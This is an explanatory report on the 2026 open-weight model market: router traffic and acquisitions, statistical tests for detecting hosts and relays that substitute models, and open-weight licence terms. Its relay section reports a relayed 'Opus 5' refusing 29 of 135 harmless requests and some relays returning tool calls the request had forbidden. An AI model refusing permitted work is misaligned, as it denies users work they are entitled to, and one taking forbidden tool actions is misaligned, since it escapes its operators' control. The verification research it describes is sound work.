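OpenRouter (2026) reported that it handled over 10 trillion tokens a day in August, for more than 10 million developers and companies. In October it processed about 790 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion a day, which was 37% more than in September, according to IT之家's *全球最大 AI 聚合平台 OpenRouter 正式并入 Stripe* (2026). The August figure is a round minimum, so the exact growth since then can't be calculated from these numbers, but traffic clearly grew fast.

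Agents account for about 76% of the October total. Their token use is hard to compare with that of ordinary conversation because an agent typically sends the whole history of its task back to the model at every step. If a task takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the task contains 100,000 tokens of text, but the model receives about 2.5 million. A rise in tokens can therefore come from longer tasks as well as from more users.

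Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 26.8% to 71.7% within a year, according to SnipVote's *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (2026). These figures may be inaccurate because they come from two AI-written summaries of Hugging Face's announcement. Both summaries give 71.7% as the current share, but only one gives the earlier figure.

OpenRouter says its volume has grown at least tenfold every year. If it grew tenfold over the year in question, the use of open-weight models rose about 27-fold and the use of closed models almost quadrupled, so the increase in open-weight models' share does not mean that customers are leaving closed models.

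Vercel, a web hosting company that runs a competing AI gateway, reported that open-weight models accounted for 56% of the tokens on its gateway in August 2026 but only 14% of the spending. An average token from a closed model therefore cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model.

The price difference seems to be smaller on OpenRouter. SnipVote gives average prices for open-weight models of $0.28 per million input tokens and $1.62 per million output tokens, about a quarter of what closed models cost. If those averages reflect what customers paid, open-weight models accounted for about 39% of spending on OpenRouter. Vercel's price ratio would put that share at about 25%.

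Kimi K3.1 Pro costs six or seven times the average at Moonshot's own rates, and Ergo costs roughly two to four times the average on Bedrock, so much of the open-weight traffic probably goes to cheaper models than the leading ones.

### Why these figures don't measure the whole market

Routers handle only part of AI use, and that part isn't representative. OpenRouter's numbers leave out people who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude, and companies that buy directly from OpenAI or use Claude through Bedrock. This probably makes closed models look less popular than they are, because most of their customers have little need for a router. Each closed model has few hosts to choose from, and they usually charge about the same.

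The figures also leave out people who use DeepSeek's own app and companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Nobody has good numbers for those companies, which can run the models without contacting the developer.

Routers also attract people who care about price. Bloomberg's *Stripe Clinches Over $7 Billion Deal to Buy AI Firm OpenRouter* attributes the company's growth mainly to developers who try different models while adding agents to their software. These developers can switch models by changing one line of code, and they have good reason to choose a cheap one when an agent will read the same text repeatedly. Their choices differ from those of, for example, a bank with a three-year cloud contract.

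Free models distort token counts further. Developers and hosts sometimes give away access to a new model for a few weeks to attract attention, and a free token counts as much as one that costs $10 per million. Such a model can reach the top of a usage ranking before anyone has decided it is worth paying for. Spending figures avoid this problem, but they give expensive models a large weight and ignore free ones, even those that people rely on.

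The figures show that developers who can easily choose between open-weight and closed models now send most of their tokens to open-weight ones. Vercel's figures, which cover a different group of customers, suggest the same. Neither set of figures shows that most AI use, or most spending on AI, has moved to open-weight models.

### Stripe and OpenRouter

Stripe, an online payments company, confirmed on 19 August 2026 that it was buying OpenRouter, which had about 90 employees. Stripe did not disclose the price, but the New York Times reported $7.5 billion and Axios more than $8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*). These figures are roughly six times OpenRouter's valuation in May, when investors valued it at about $1.3 billion. Stripe announced on 10 or 11 November that it had completed the purchase (IT之家 gives both dates).

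*Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer*, by the analyst firm Forrester, suggests that the price reflects Stripe's new position on both sides of the same sale. Stripe already handles payments for companies that sell AI models, and OpenRouter helps customers decide which of these models to buy. Forrester adds that a router can influence which hosts get work.

This influence could work through the price rule. A small change to the formula would move a great deal of money between hosts, and most customers would not notice because they never choose a host. Stripe could, for example, favour hosts that use its payment services. There is no public evidence that it has done anything like this, and the purchase is less than a month old.

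OpenRouter promised in August that its name, product and plans would stay the same. It also promised to treat all models equally, whatever a host or parent company might want, and to base routing only on what is best for the user. The last promise is hard to check, because what is best for a user depends on how much they care about price, speed and quality. Publishing the default routing formula makes routing easier to check, because a customer can send a few thousand requests and see whether the hosts' shares roughly match it.

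OpenRouter's decisions affect more people now that Hugging Face sends its requests for language models through it. In November OpenRouter removed three hosts, including Together AI, after prompts had leaked, as IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商* reports. These hosts presumably lost Hugging Face's business too. The removal may well have been justified, but before the switch on 16 November Hugging Face would have made its own decision about them.

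A router can't easily abuse this position, because the shared API format makes it simple for customers to leave. A host that OpenRouter drops can still sell directly or through another router. But it loses the customers who rely on OpenRouter's default settings, and those customers are the least likely to look for it elsewhere.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. The deal is still pending, and the companies expect to complete it in the first half of 2027. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) cites an October Reuters report that the US Department of Justice has opened an inquiry into the deal's effect on competition. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and a prominent supporter of open-weight models, resigned in November. His interim successor, Colette Kress, had not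 commented on the deal as of Lee's *With Jensen Huang Gone, Hugging Face’s CEO Is Doubling Down*.

Nvidia makes most of the accelerators that run large models, so it would own the main source of the files as well as supply most of the hardware. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late* reports technology blogger Tim Cadenbach's concern that Nvidia might gradually favour its own technology. It could show its products more prominently in Hugging Face's search results, or give better support to models adapted to its chips. That would hurt AMD and other chipmakers more than it would hurt people looking for a model.

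Hugging Face seems unlikely to close, though other bloggers fear it will and advise people to download models while they can. Nvidia has said that developers will still be able to upload and download models, and it has a commercial reason to keep that promise, because people who use open-weight models need hardware to run them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has also said the site will remain. He says Hugging Face went to Nvidia because open-source AI needed more computing power, support and visibility.

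Individual models can disappear even if the site stays open. In October, Hugging Face removed a modified version of GLM-5.3 for breaking its content policy, though Qazinform cites a security publication that found no evidence of a connection with Nvidia. Removal does not affect existing copies. Keeping a copy is much easier than running one, since the full files of Kimi K3 fit on a single 2 TB drive.

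## Does the user get the model that was named?

A request to a hosted model includes the model's name, and the reply usually repeats it. The repeated name doesn't prove that the named model produced the reply, because the host can put any name there. A host that charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro but runs a much smaller model would save most of its costs, and the customer would still receive plausible text.

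Researchers have found many hosts and resellers whose answers differ from those of the developer's own service. Two companies can honestly run the same weights and get different answers, so a difference alone isn't evidence of fraud.

### Honest reasons for different answers

Some hosts compress a model further than its developer did. Others make mistakes with the chat template, the fixed format for joining a conversation's messages into one text with markers between them. A model learns one format in training, so a wrong marker may make its answers worse even if the host runs the right weights.

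Hosts also choose different sampling settings. The most important is temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less probable token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable one. A host may also exclude very unlikely tokens, penalise repetition or add its own instructions (a system prompt) before the user's text. Few hosts document these choices.

Software faults can also change what the user gets. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being picked. The fault went unnoticed for weeks, and some users got Thai or Chinese characters in reply to English questions.

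Even a host with no faults and the right settings won't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result, and a busy server adds in a different order from a quiet one. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model at temperature zero gave 80 different answers when sent the same prompt 1,000 times.

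### How little a single answer can prove

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while GPT-4o mostly varied between 42, 37 and 57. Suppose GPT-4o answers 42 a third of the time, and a service that advertises GPT-4o replies "42". That reply is three times as likely from Qwen3-Max as from GPT-4o, which is weak evidence that the service is running Qwen3-Max. Ten such replies in a row would be about 59,000 times as likely from Qwen3-Max.

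A longer answer gives more evidence of which model wrote it, but two good models can write nearly the same paragraph, and a good model sometimes gives a bad answer. The tester therefore needs many answers, and needs to know how much they vary when the host serves the model it names.

### Comparing samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) treats this question as a standard statistical problem, the two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

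To compare two answers, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character or token. It then calculates three averages: the similarity among the trusted answers, the similarity among the host's answers, and the similarity between the two groups. The difference between the groups is

*D* = *S*(trusted) + *S*(host) − 2 × *S*(between).

If the answers within each group match at 60% of positions, and answers from different groups match at 50%, *D* is 0.6 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 0.2. If both groups come from the same source, *D* should be close to zero. To find out how large *D* can get by chance, the tester can mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate *D*, many times.

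Bruckner reports that Gao, Liang and Guestrin found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models gave answers incompatible with Meta's published weights. Heavy compression or unusual settings could also produce this result, so the 11 endpoints weren't necessarily running a different model. The finding is now mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and hosts have changed their software many times.

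### Checking tokens against a trusted copy

Much of the variation between answers comes from the random choice of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues describe a method, Token-DiFR, that removes this variation by having the host and the tester use the same random numbers.

A model gives each possible token a score. Many programs then add a separate random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each score and pick the token with the highest total. A formula generates the random numbers from a starting number called a seed, so anyone with the same seed gets the same numbers.

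The tester feeds the host's finished answer into a trusted copy of the model, which calculates the token scores at every position. The tester then adds the same random numbers to the scores and checks whether the host's token has the highest total. For example, at temperature 1, if token A has a score of 5.0 and a random number of 0.3, and token B has 4.8 and 1.0, the totals are 5.3 and 5.8. The host should return B, and if it returned A, the tester records a discrepancy of 0.5. Rounding differences rarely change which token has the highest total unless the totals are almost equal, so an honest host's average discrepancy stays very small.

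In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens from honest runs matched exactly. With 300 tokens, a model compressed to four bits had a larger discrepancy than the original in over 99.9% of comparisons. Checking an answer also takes less computing time than generating it, because the trusted copy can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once.

The tester needs the weights, so a customer can't use this method on GPT-6 Astra or Claude. The tester also needs a machine large enough to run the model. Hosts don't normally share their seeds, but at temperature zero there are no random numbers to match, so any customer with the weights and such a machine can run the check.

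The test's sensitivity depends on how much variation the tester accepts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues allowed for two types of GPU, they had trouble distinguishing a sampling temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in a mixture-of-experts model.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Bruckner's method fingerprints a model without access to its weights. It uses ten small tasks, such as naming a random city or a favourite colour, in each of four languages. Most models answered each of the 40 prompts up to 30 times, and the frequencies of those answers form the model's fingerprint. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

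To check a host, the tester compares the host's answer frequencies with those from a trusted service, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for no answers in common. The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between two different models. If the tester sets the distance limit so that false alarms and missed substitutions are equally common, the error rate is 7.3% with the full set of prompts and 10.6% with eight prompts, or about 120 one-word answers.

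A 7.3% error rate is too high to justify accusing anyone. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints ran the wrong model, the test would catch about 46 and also flag about 69 that ran the right one. The test is good enough for choosing which endpoints to examine more closely.

Legitimate differences between hosts make it harder to tell whether a user got the model that was named. When two hosts served the same model, the median distance rose to 0.23. Ten of 34 such pairs were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The typical distance between different models is much larger than this 5% cutoff, so Bruckner overstates the result by describing these ten as differing more than two distinct models typically do.

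Bruckner also found that the fingerprint of Palmyra X5, which Writer markets as its own model, was as close to a Qwen model's as two samples from the same model usually are to each other. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding and makes no claim about Writer's intentions.

### When the host replaces only some requests

These error rates apply to a host that uses another model for everything. A host could also replace only a fraction *f* of requests. If the advertised model answers a set of questions correctly with probability *a*, and the substitute with probability *b*, the customer measures an accuracy of

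(1 − *f*)*a* + *fb* = *a* − *f*(*a* − *b*).

The accuracy gap between the host and the real model is therefore *f* times the gap for full replacement. If the two models have accuracies of 70% and 50%, full replacement produces a gap of 20 percentage points, and replacing the model for 10% of requests produces a gap of 2 points.

The random error in a measured accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a gap one tenth as large takes about 100 times as many questions. A test with an 80% chance of finding the 20-point gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm needs about 90 answers each from the host and the trusted service. For the 2-point gap, it needs about 8,400 from each.

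A substitute is easier to detect if it often gives answers that the real model almost never gives. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) shows that the number of requests needed to detect it can then grow with 1/*f* instead of 1/*f*², where *f* is the share of requests the substitute answers. If half of the substitute's answers are of this kind, then with full replacement, five requests give at least a 95% chance of seeing one. With 10% replacement, it takes 59 requests, about twelve times as many.

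They tested this by asking models for random digits and mixing the answers. A practical version of their test, with 80 requests, caught 30% replacement in 85% of cases and raised a false alarm in 1.7%. The 85% applies to the 218 of 272 model pairs that differed enough for the test to work. Many of the remaining 54 pairs were closely related models, such as two Qwen models.

Partial replacement is much harder to detect than full replacement, but it also saves far less money. A host that sends 10% of its requests to another model saves at most 10% of its running costs, even if the other model is free.

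### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an October paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses partial replacement and honest variation together. Its test relies on the fact that an honest host's settings usually affect all its answers in a similar way, whereas partial replacement makes some answers stand out from the rest.

1. The tester sends 200 different prompts to the host and runs each answer through a trusted copy of the advertised model.
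2. For each answer, the tester measures how improbable its tokens are compared with what the model would normally produce. The result is a score in standard deviations, with 0 for a typical answer.
3. The tester looks for the temperature at which the 200 scores come closest to adding up to zero. This cancels much of the effect of the host's settings.
4. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3.

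An honest host also has a few such answers. To set the limit, the researchers ran the advertised model themselves under 16 to 19 combinations of settings that honest hosts might use. For long answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was five, so the test flags a host with six or more.

They tried the method on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When they did not count repetition penalties as an honest setting, the method wrongly flagged the service run by Qwen's developer 27% of the time, because the developer applies such a penalty.

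To measure how often the test catches cheating, they replaced 10% of the answers with answers from other models.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Caught with short answers | Caught with long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
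| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The detection rate is at least 69% in 13 of the 16 cases, which is very good for 200 requests. The test is weak at detecting the previous release of the same model, which it missed completely in one set-up, even with twice as many requests. In the same short-answer tests, an adapted version of Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test never reached a 69% detection rate for the main substitutes.

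For models of about 30 billion parameters, the test costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on one GPU. Checking a frontier-scale model would cost far more.

The test can also flag honest but unusual hosts. One endpoint openly adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged it 79% of the time on short answers and 99% on long ones. With long answers from Gemma, the test flagged some endpoints that use 4-bit weights about a third of the time. Whether those flags count as false alarms depends on what the host promised its customers.

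### What tests of hosts have found

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) compared DeepSeek's own service with six other hosts of the same model, including Alibaba's cloud, Baidu and DigitalOcean. The researchers gave each service 12 fixed texts to continue many times and compared how often each continuation appeared. All six hosts differed from DeepSeek by more than chance could explain, while a second sample from DeepSeek did not. Tencent competes with several of these hosts, but it has published the code, so others can repeat the test.

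These differences had little visible effect on a benchmark of difficult science questions, but they may matter more in long tasks. DigitalOcean had the largest occasional deviations. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 83% on the tasks needing the least model output to 14% on those needing the most. This is only weak evidence, because long tasks are usually harder on any host and DigitalOcean's gap to the comparison did not widen steadily with length.

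Moonshot checks hosts in a more practical way, using its Kimi Vendor Verifier to send a host about 4,000 requests and compare the results with those of Moonshot's own service. Wu, Ying and colleagues say the requests test whether the model uses tools at the right moments and in the right format, and how well it handles images, long reasoning and coding. Karvonen and colleagues report that in an earlier version, for Kimi K2, some hosts' tool use was only 61 to 72% similar to the reference.

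This kind of check is more useful to the host than a statistical distance, because failed tool calls point to something the host can fix. Moonshot competes with the hosts it checks, so it has a reason to make them look bad, but it also has a reason to want them to do well, since customers may blame Kimi for a host's mistakes. A host can pass the verifier while running a slightly different version of the model, which many customers would accept.

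### Relays that resell closed models

Relays resell access to models, often closed ones, to customers who want a lower price or can't buy from the developer. Customers have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can only compare the relay with the developer's own API.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), by Yage Zhang and colleagues, identified 17 of these services, which it calls "shadow APIs", and tested three. Zhang, Zhang and Qin report that about 45.8% of the endpoints failed an identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Three services are too few to estimate how common this is.

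*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the models' developers, nine about the same and one more.

For each of the two models, the researchers chose 25 questions that the real model usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. Some concerned recent events, and others needed knowledge or skill that small models tend to lack. The researchers put every question to each relay and to the official API five times. They flagged a relay if its accuracy differed from the official API's by more than chance would explain. If the difference was at least 20 points, they accepted somewhat weaker statistical evidence.

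The researchers flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the other ten. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), so the link with price is plausible but unproven. After seeing this result, they added another check, which gave p = 0.02, but they warn that it is not stronger evidence.

Some of the differences were large. One cheap relay answered 41% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, while the official API answered all of them correctly. Other differences were just a few points and could easily be noise, particularly since the statistics treat five answers to the same question as independent.

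The researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Of the 35 combinations of relay and model that they could retest, nine were flagged both times, five only the first time and two only the second. One relay that charged the official price matched Astra in October's first round and fell 25 points short in the second. When asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered as if the prize had not yet been awarded. These answers are consistent with the relay sending some requests to an older model, but they don't prove it.

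In tests for tampering, the researchers found no harmful additions among 3,332 answers about code and software installation. But four relays returned tool calls that the request had forbidden. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one relay, and none in the second round. The researchers didn't execute any. An app that runs every tool call it receives could act against its own settings, so it should check permissions itself.

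Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. For one short question, the official API counted 36 tokens and three relays counted more than 4,400. Either a long hidden system prompt or false counting would explain this. The relay with the largest surplus appears to add a coding app's instructions to requests.

The researchers could compare account balances with reported usage at six relays, and the charges matched to the cent. Only one of the six had a surplus above 4,000 tokens, and it charged for them, making the short question's input cost about 17 times as much as 36 tokens would have. Most of the surplus was billed at the lower price for cached text, and a surplus that size would hardly matter on a request of 50,000 tokens.

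Hidden instructions could also explain part of the accuracy gap without any change of model. In an early trial, Opus 5 got 6 of 40 questions right when the researchers instructed it to decline questions it couldn't answer, and 20 right without that instruction.

A relay that passed the test may still have sent some requests to a different model. In simulations, the test caught every case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a quarter of the requests, but only 4% of cases in which GPT-6 Luna answered a quarter of those meant for Astra.

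Neither this study nor API-TAIL can show how often companies sell one model under another's name. Mei, Tian and colleagues created the substitutions themselves, and they relied on the hosts' documentation and a brief check to classify endpoints as honest. Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested real relays but couldn't identify the model behind any of them. Their sample wasn't random, as it included only services with an English interface that accept cards or PayPal. They don't name the relays, so customers can't use the results to choose one. The results also shouldn't be applied to established hosts of open-weight models, which are a different kind of business.

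### Proofs that need the host's cooperation

A host that wants to prove what it runs can send a compressed record of the model's activations with each answer. Activations are the intermediate numbers a model produces as it processes a token. A tester with the weights can recompute them and check them against the record. Karvonen and colleagues' version of this method, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit compression of a model from two tokens.

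Such a record shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it, because a host could take text from elsewhere and run it through the model afterwards. Token-DiFR checks the choice of tokens, so the two methods complement each other.

Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that the host did the whole calculation correctly, without the tester repeating it, but they are far too slow. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is many times larger.

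Trusted hardware is more practical. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying that program. The customer's software checks the signature before it sends any text. The customer still has to trust the chip's maker, and the signed statement has to cover the weights as well as the program.

For closed models, the developer could sign each answer. If the signature covered the model's name, the request and the answer, a relay couldn't change the answer or pass off another model's work as the developer's. The relay could still overcharge unless the signature also covered the token count. Developers would have to introduce such signatures, and relays would have to pass them on. Wu, Zhao and colleagues note that the ordinary relay services they tested don't support such proof.

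### Safety tests and research

Someone who tests a model's safety through a relay is testing whatever the relay runs, including its hidden instructions and filters. Suppose the named model gives dangerous help in 0.1% of attempts and a cheaper one does so in 5%. If the relay sends 10% of requests to the cheaper model, the tester measures 0.59%, almost six times the true rate, and the developer can't reproduce most of the failures. A more cautious substitute or an extra filter can also hide a real weakness.

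In the relay study, one relay's "Opus 5" refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, while the official API refused one. Another relay disabled three of the researchers' access keys after safety refusals. A tester who sends many dangerous-looking requests through such a service might lose access halfway through, or conclude that Opus 5 is much more cautious than it is.

Other research has the same problem. A paper that reports how "GPT-6 Astra" performed through a relay may describe a different model, and later researchers can't repeat the work if the relay has since changed its supplier. Partial replacement is particularly hard to detect because it can look like ordinary random variation in the results.

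Researchers can avoid most of this by using the developer's own API for closed models. For open-weight models, they can use one host throughout the study, report its name and the precision of the weights in the paper, and repeat a small set of reference questions during the study. Downloading the weights and running them on a rented server is safer for very important results. At Spheron's November price, renting a server that can run Kimi K3 costs about $1,300 a day.

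## What control does a developer keep after publishing the weights?

Once other people have copies of a model's weights, the developer can't take them back, even by deleting the files from Hugging Face. It can't see what people do with those copies, because a server running Moonshot's Kimi K3 never has to contact Moonshot. It also can't make anyone install a corrected version. If Moonshot found that K3 gave dangerous answers to certain questions, it could change its own service the same day and publish new files, but each host would decide whether to replace the old ones.

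The developer still writes the licence, decides when and how much to publish, signs contracts with hosts and chooses what the model learns in training. These powers matter more when the model is very large, because few companies can run it. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, published the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. Its Hugging Face page has shown 978 downloads in a month, while Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads for all its Qwen models, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026). The monthly count may understate use of the model, because one download can supply many machines and other sites also offer the files. Even so, a developer that agrees terms with a fairly small number of hosts can influence how most people use such a model.

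### The Kimi K3 licence

The Kimi K3 licence lets anyone copy, modify, run and sell the model free of charge. It then adds two duties for large businesses.

The K3 licence requires some companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before they use the model commercially. This applies if the company or any of its affiliates sells access to models, and the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The licence calls this kind of business "Model as a Service" and defines it as giving others inference or fine-tuning with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data".

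The other duty is to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently in any commercial product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Neither duty applies to internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners".

The $20 million limit applies to all of a host's revenue, so a host that earns $15 million a year from renting out GPUs and $10 million from selling access to various models needs an agreement even if K3 brings in almost nothing. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, a newsletter article, calls the limit "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The server speeds and prices given earlier support this. One busy server with eight B300s, selling K3's output tokens at Moonshot's launch price, would bring in about $820,000 a year, so a start-up with 25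 such servers would be over the limit.

The duty also covers "any commercial purpose", which includes much more than hosting K3. Because Amazon sells access to other models on Bedrock, it would need an agreement even to use its own copy of K3 in a shopping assistant.

A router such as OpenRouter is in a different position. Its owner, Stripe, has far more than $20 million in revenue, but the definition excludes "mere relaying of requests to models hosted by others". A router doesn't hold a copy of the weights, so it may not be a licensee at all. If one of its hosts lacks a required agreement, the host is in breach. The position would be less clear if OpenRouter or Stripe began to run models for customers itself, since the group would then have a Model as a Service business. The group could still rely on the exemption for certified partners if it sent K3 requests only to them. It is also arguable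 whether "mere relaying" covers routers that rewrite prompts or choose the model.

The coding assistant from the earlier example also falls outside the definition, which excludes products that offer the model only within specific features. Its maker can run its own copy of K3 without an agreement if no affiliate sells access to models, but it must display the model's name once the product is large enough. If the maker buys access from a certified partner instead, it can use any name for the model.

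It is less clear what happens if the app maker buys access from a small, uncertified host. Yuskeselieva points out in *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* that an app maker who uses a model through a host never downloads it. The licence may not bind someone who has never received the files.

| Business | Needs an agreement? | Must display "Kimi K3"? |
|---|---|---|
| Host, group revenue above $20 million a year | Yes | Only for a product above the size limits |
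| Host, group revenue below that | No | Practically never |
| Router that only forwards requests | No | Probably not |
| App with its own copy, no affiliate selling model access | No | Only above the size limits |
| App using a certified partner | No | No |
| Company using K3 only internally | No | No |

### How other licences compare

The MIT licence only requires users to keep the copyright notice and the licence text with any copies. Apache 2.0 is nearly as permissive. It also grants rights to any patents the developer has on the software and requires people to mark the files they change. Under either licence, a large cloud company can sell access to a model without paying the developer.

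Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Its K2 models had a modified MIT licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* classes as permissive. That licence included the display duty but didn't require hosts to sign anything. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, notes that Moonshot no longer calls its licence for K3 a modified MIT licence, and that it consistently describes K3 as "open weight" and doesn't claim that it is open source.

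Meta's Llama licences affect far fewer companies. The Indian Express reports that they require a commercial agreement only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) counts users at the time of the model's release, so a start-up that passes the limit later does not need an agreement. The clause was evidently aimed at a handful of Meta's rivals.

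Llama's licences restrict what people may do with the models and, in some cases, exclude users based on their location. Meta attaches a policy that prohibits various harmful uses. The Llama 4 policy, reproduced by ScanCode LicenseDB, also withholds rights to the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from people living in the European Union and companies based there, as the Llama 3.2 policy did. They may still use products that other companies build with these models. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* argues that such terms fail the standard definition of open-source software, which allows no restrictions on who may use a program or for what.

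The K3 licence has no comparable list of prohibited uses. Licensees only have to comply with the law. Moonshot therefore has little basis in the licence for objecting to a use that is harmful but legal.

Alibaba licenses each of its three Qwen3.8 models differently. The smallest, with 27 billion parameters, has an Apache 2.0 licence. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next comes under the Qwen Community License, which a user has posted on the model's page. That licence excludes relaying in almost the same words as Moonshot's, but it sets no revenue limit, so even a tiny host needs a separate licence. So does anyone who sells an "AI Work Assistant", a product mainly for coding or office work. For the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, hosts and makers of such assistants need a separate licence only if their revenue exceeds $50 million a year, according to eWeek and the newsletter article *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

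| Licence | Example | Who needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2.5 | Nobody |
| Llama | Llama 3.2 | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 | Groups that sell model access and have revenue above $20 million a year |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Hosts and work assistants with revenue above $50 million a year |
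| Qwen Community | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | All hosts and work assistants |

A company that makes a coding assistant could therefore base its choice between Kimi and Qwen on the licence. It can run Kimi K3 without asking anyone, but would need Alibaba's permission to run Qwen's Flash-Next. Alibaba has its own coding assistant, Qoder, so it would be licensing a competitor.

None of these changes applies to models that are already out. Someone who downloaded K2.5 under the modified MIT licence still has it on those terms, however strict Moonshot makes its later licences. (Whether the newer licences count as open under EU law is a separate question.)

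### Enforcement

The best-known dispute over an open-weight licence involved Cursor, which makes a coding app. In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2 without saying that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that Moonshot first raised concerns about a possible licence violation. Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence seemed to require Cursor to show Kimi's name because Cursor's reported revenue was above $20 million a month.

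Within about a day, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said, in a statement reproduced by Willison, that Cursor used K2.5 through the host Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. A Cursor co-founder admitted that not mentioning Kimi had been "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. K3's exemption for certified partners would presumably cover a case like this.

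Moonshot had a good chance of finding out because Composer 2 was a popular product and outsiders examined it. A company that used K2.5 for a less visible service could easily have gone unnoticed. The tests in the previous section can suggest that one model is derived from another, but someone has to suspect this before they would run them.

Restrictions on use are harder to enforce than restrictions on business. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, 2024) reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta said this broke its policy, but it could not take the model back.

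Neither case led to a known lawsuit. A developer that did sue might first have to show that it owns something the law protects. It is uncertain whether copyright covers weights, since an automatic process sets the numbers. The developer could argue breach of contract instead, but only against someone who had accepted the terms. A large cloud company would probably rather sign an agreement than be the first to test these questions in court. Someone who runs a model anonymously, or in a country where the developer can't easily sue, faces much less legal risk.

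### Agreements with hosts

A contract can give a developer rights that it couldn't enforce against the public. For Moonshot, the most important is a share of the revenue. *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model* (Nellis and Baptista) cites a source who says that Moonshot asks for up to 30%. DigitalOcean, an American host of K3, confirmed that it has a commercial agreement but gave no details. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, has disclosed a revenue-sharing agreement but not the percentage.

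At K3's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30% share would be $4.50. A host with the $8.67 cost calculated earlier for a server with 64 users would keep $1.83 instead of $6.33. Its break-even price would rise from $8.67 to about $12.40, so the share also protects Moonshot's own service from being undercut. According to Willison, seven hosts already offered K3 on OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights, and most charged the same input price as Moonshot.

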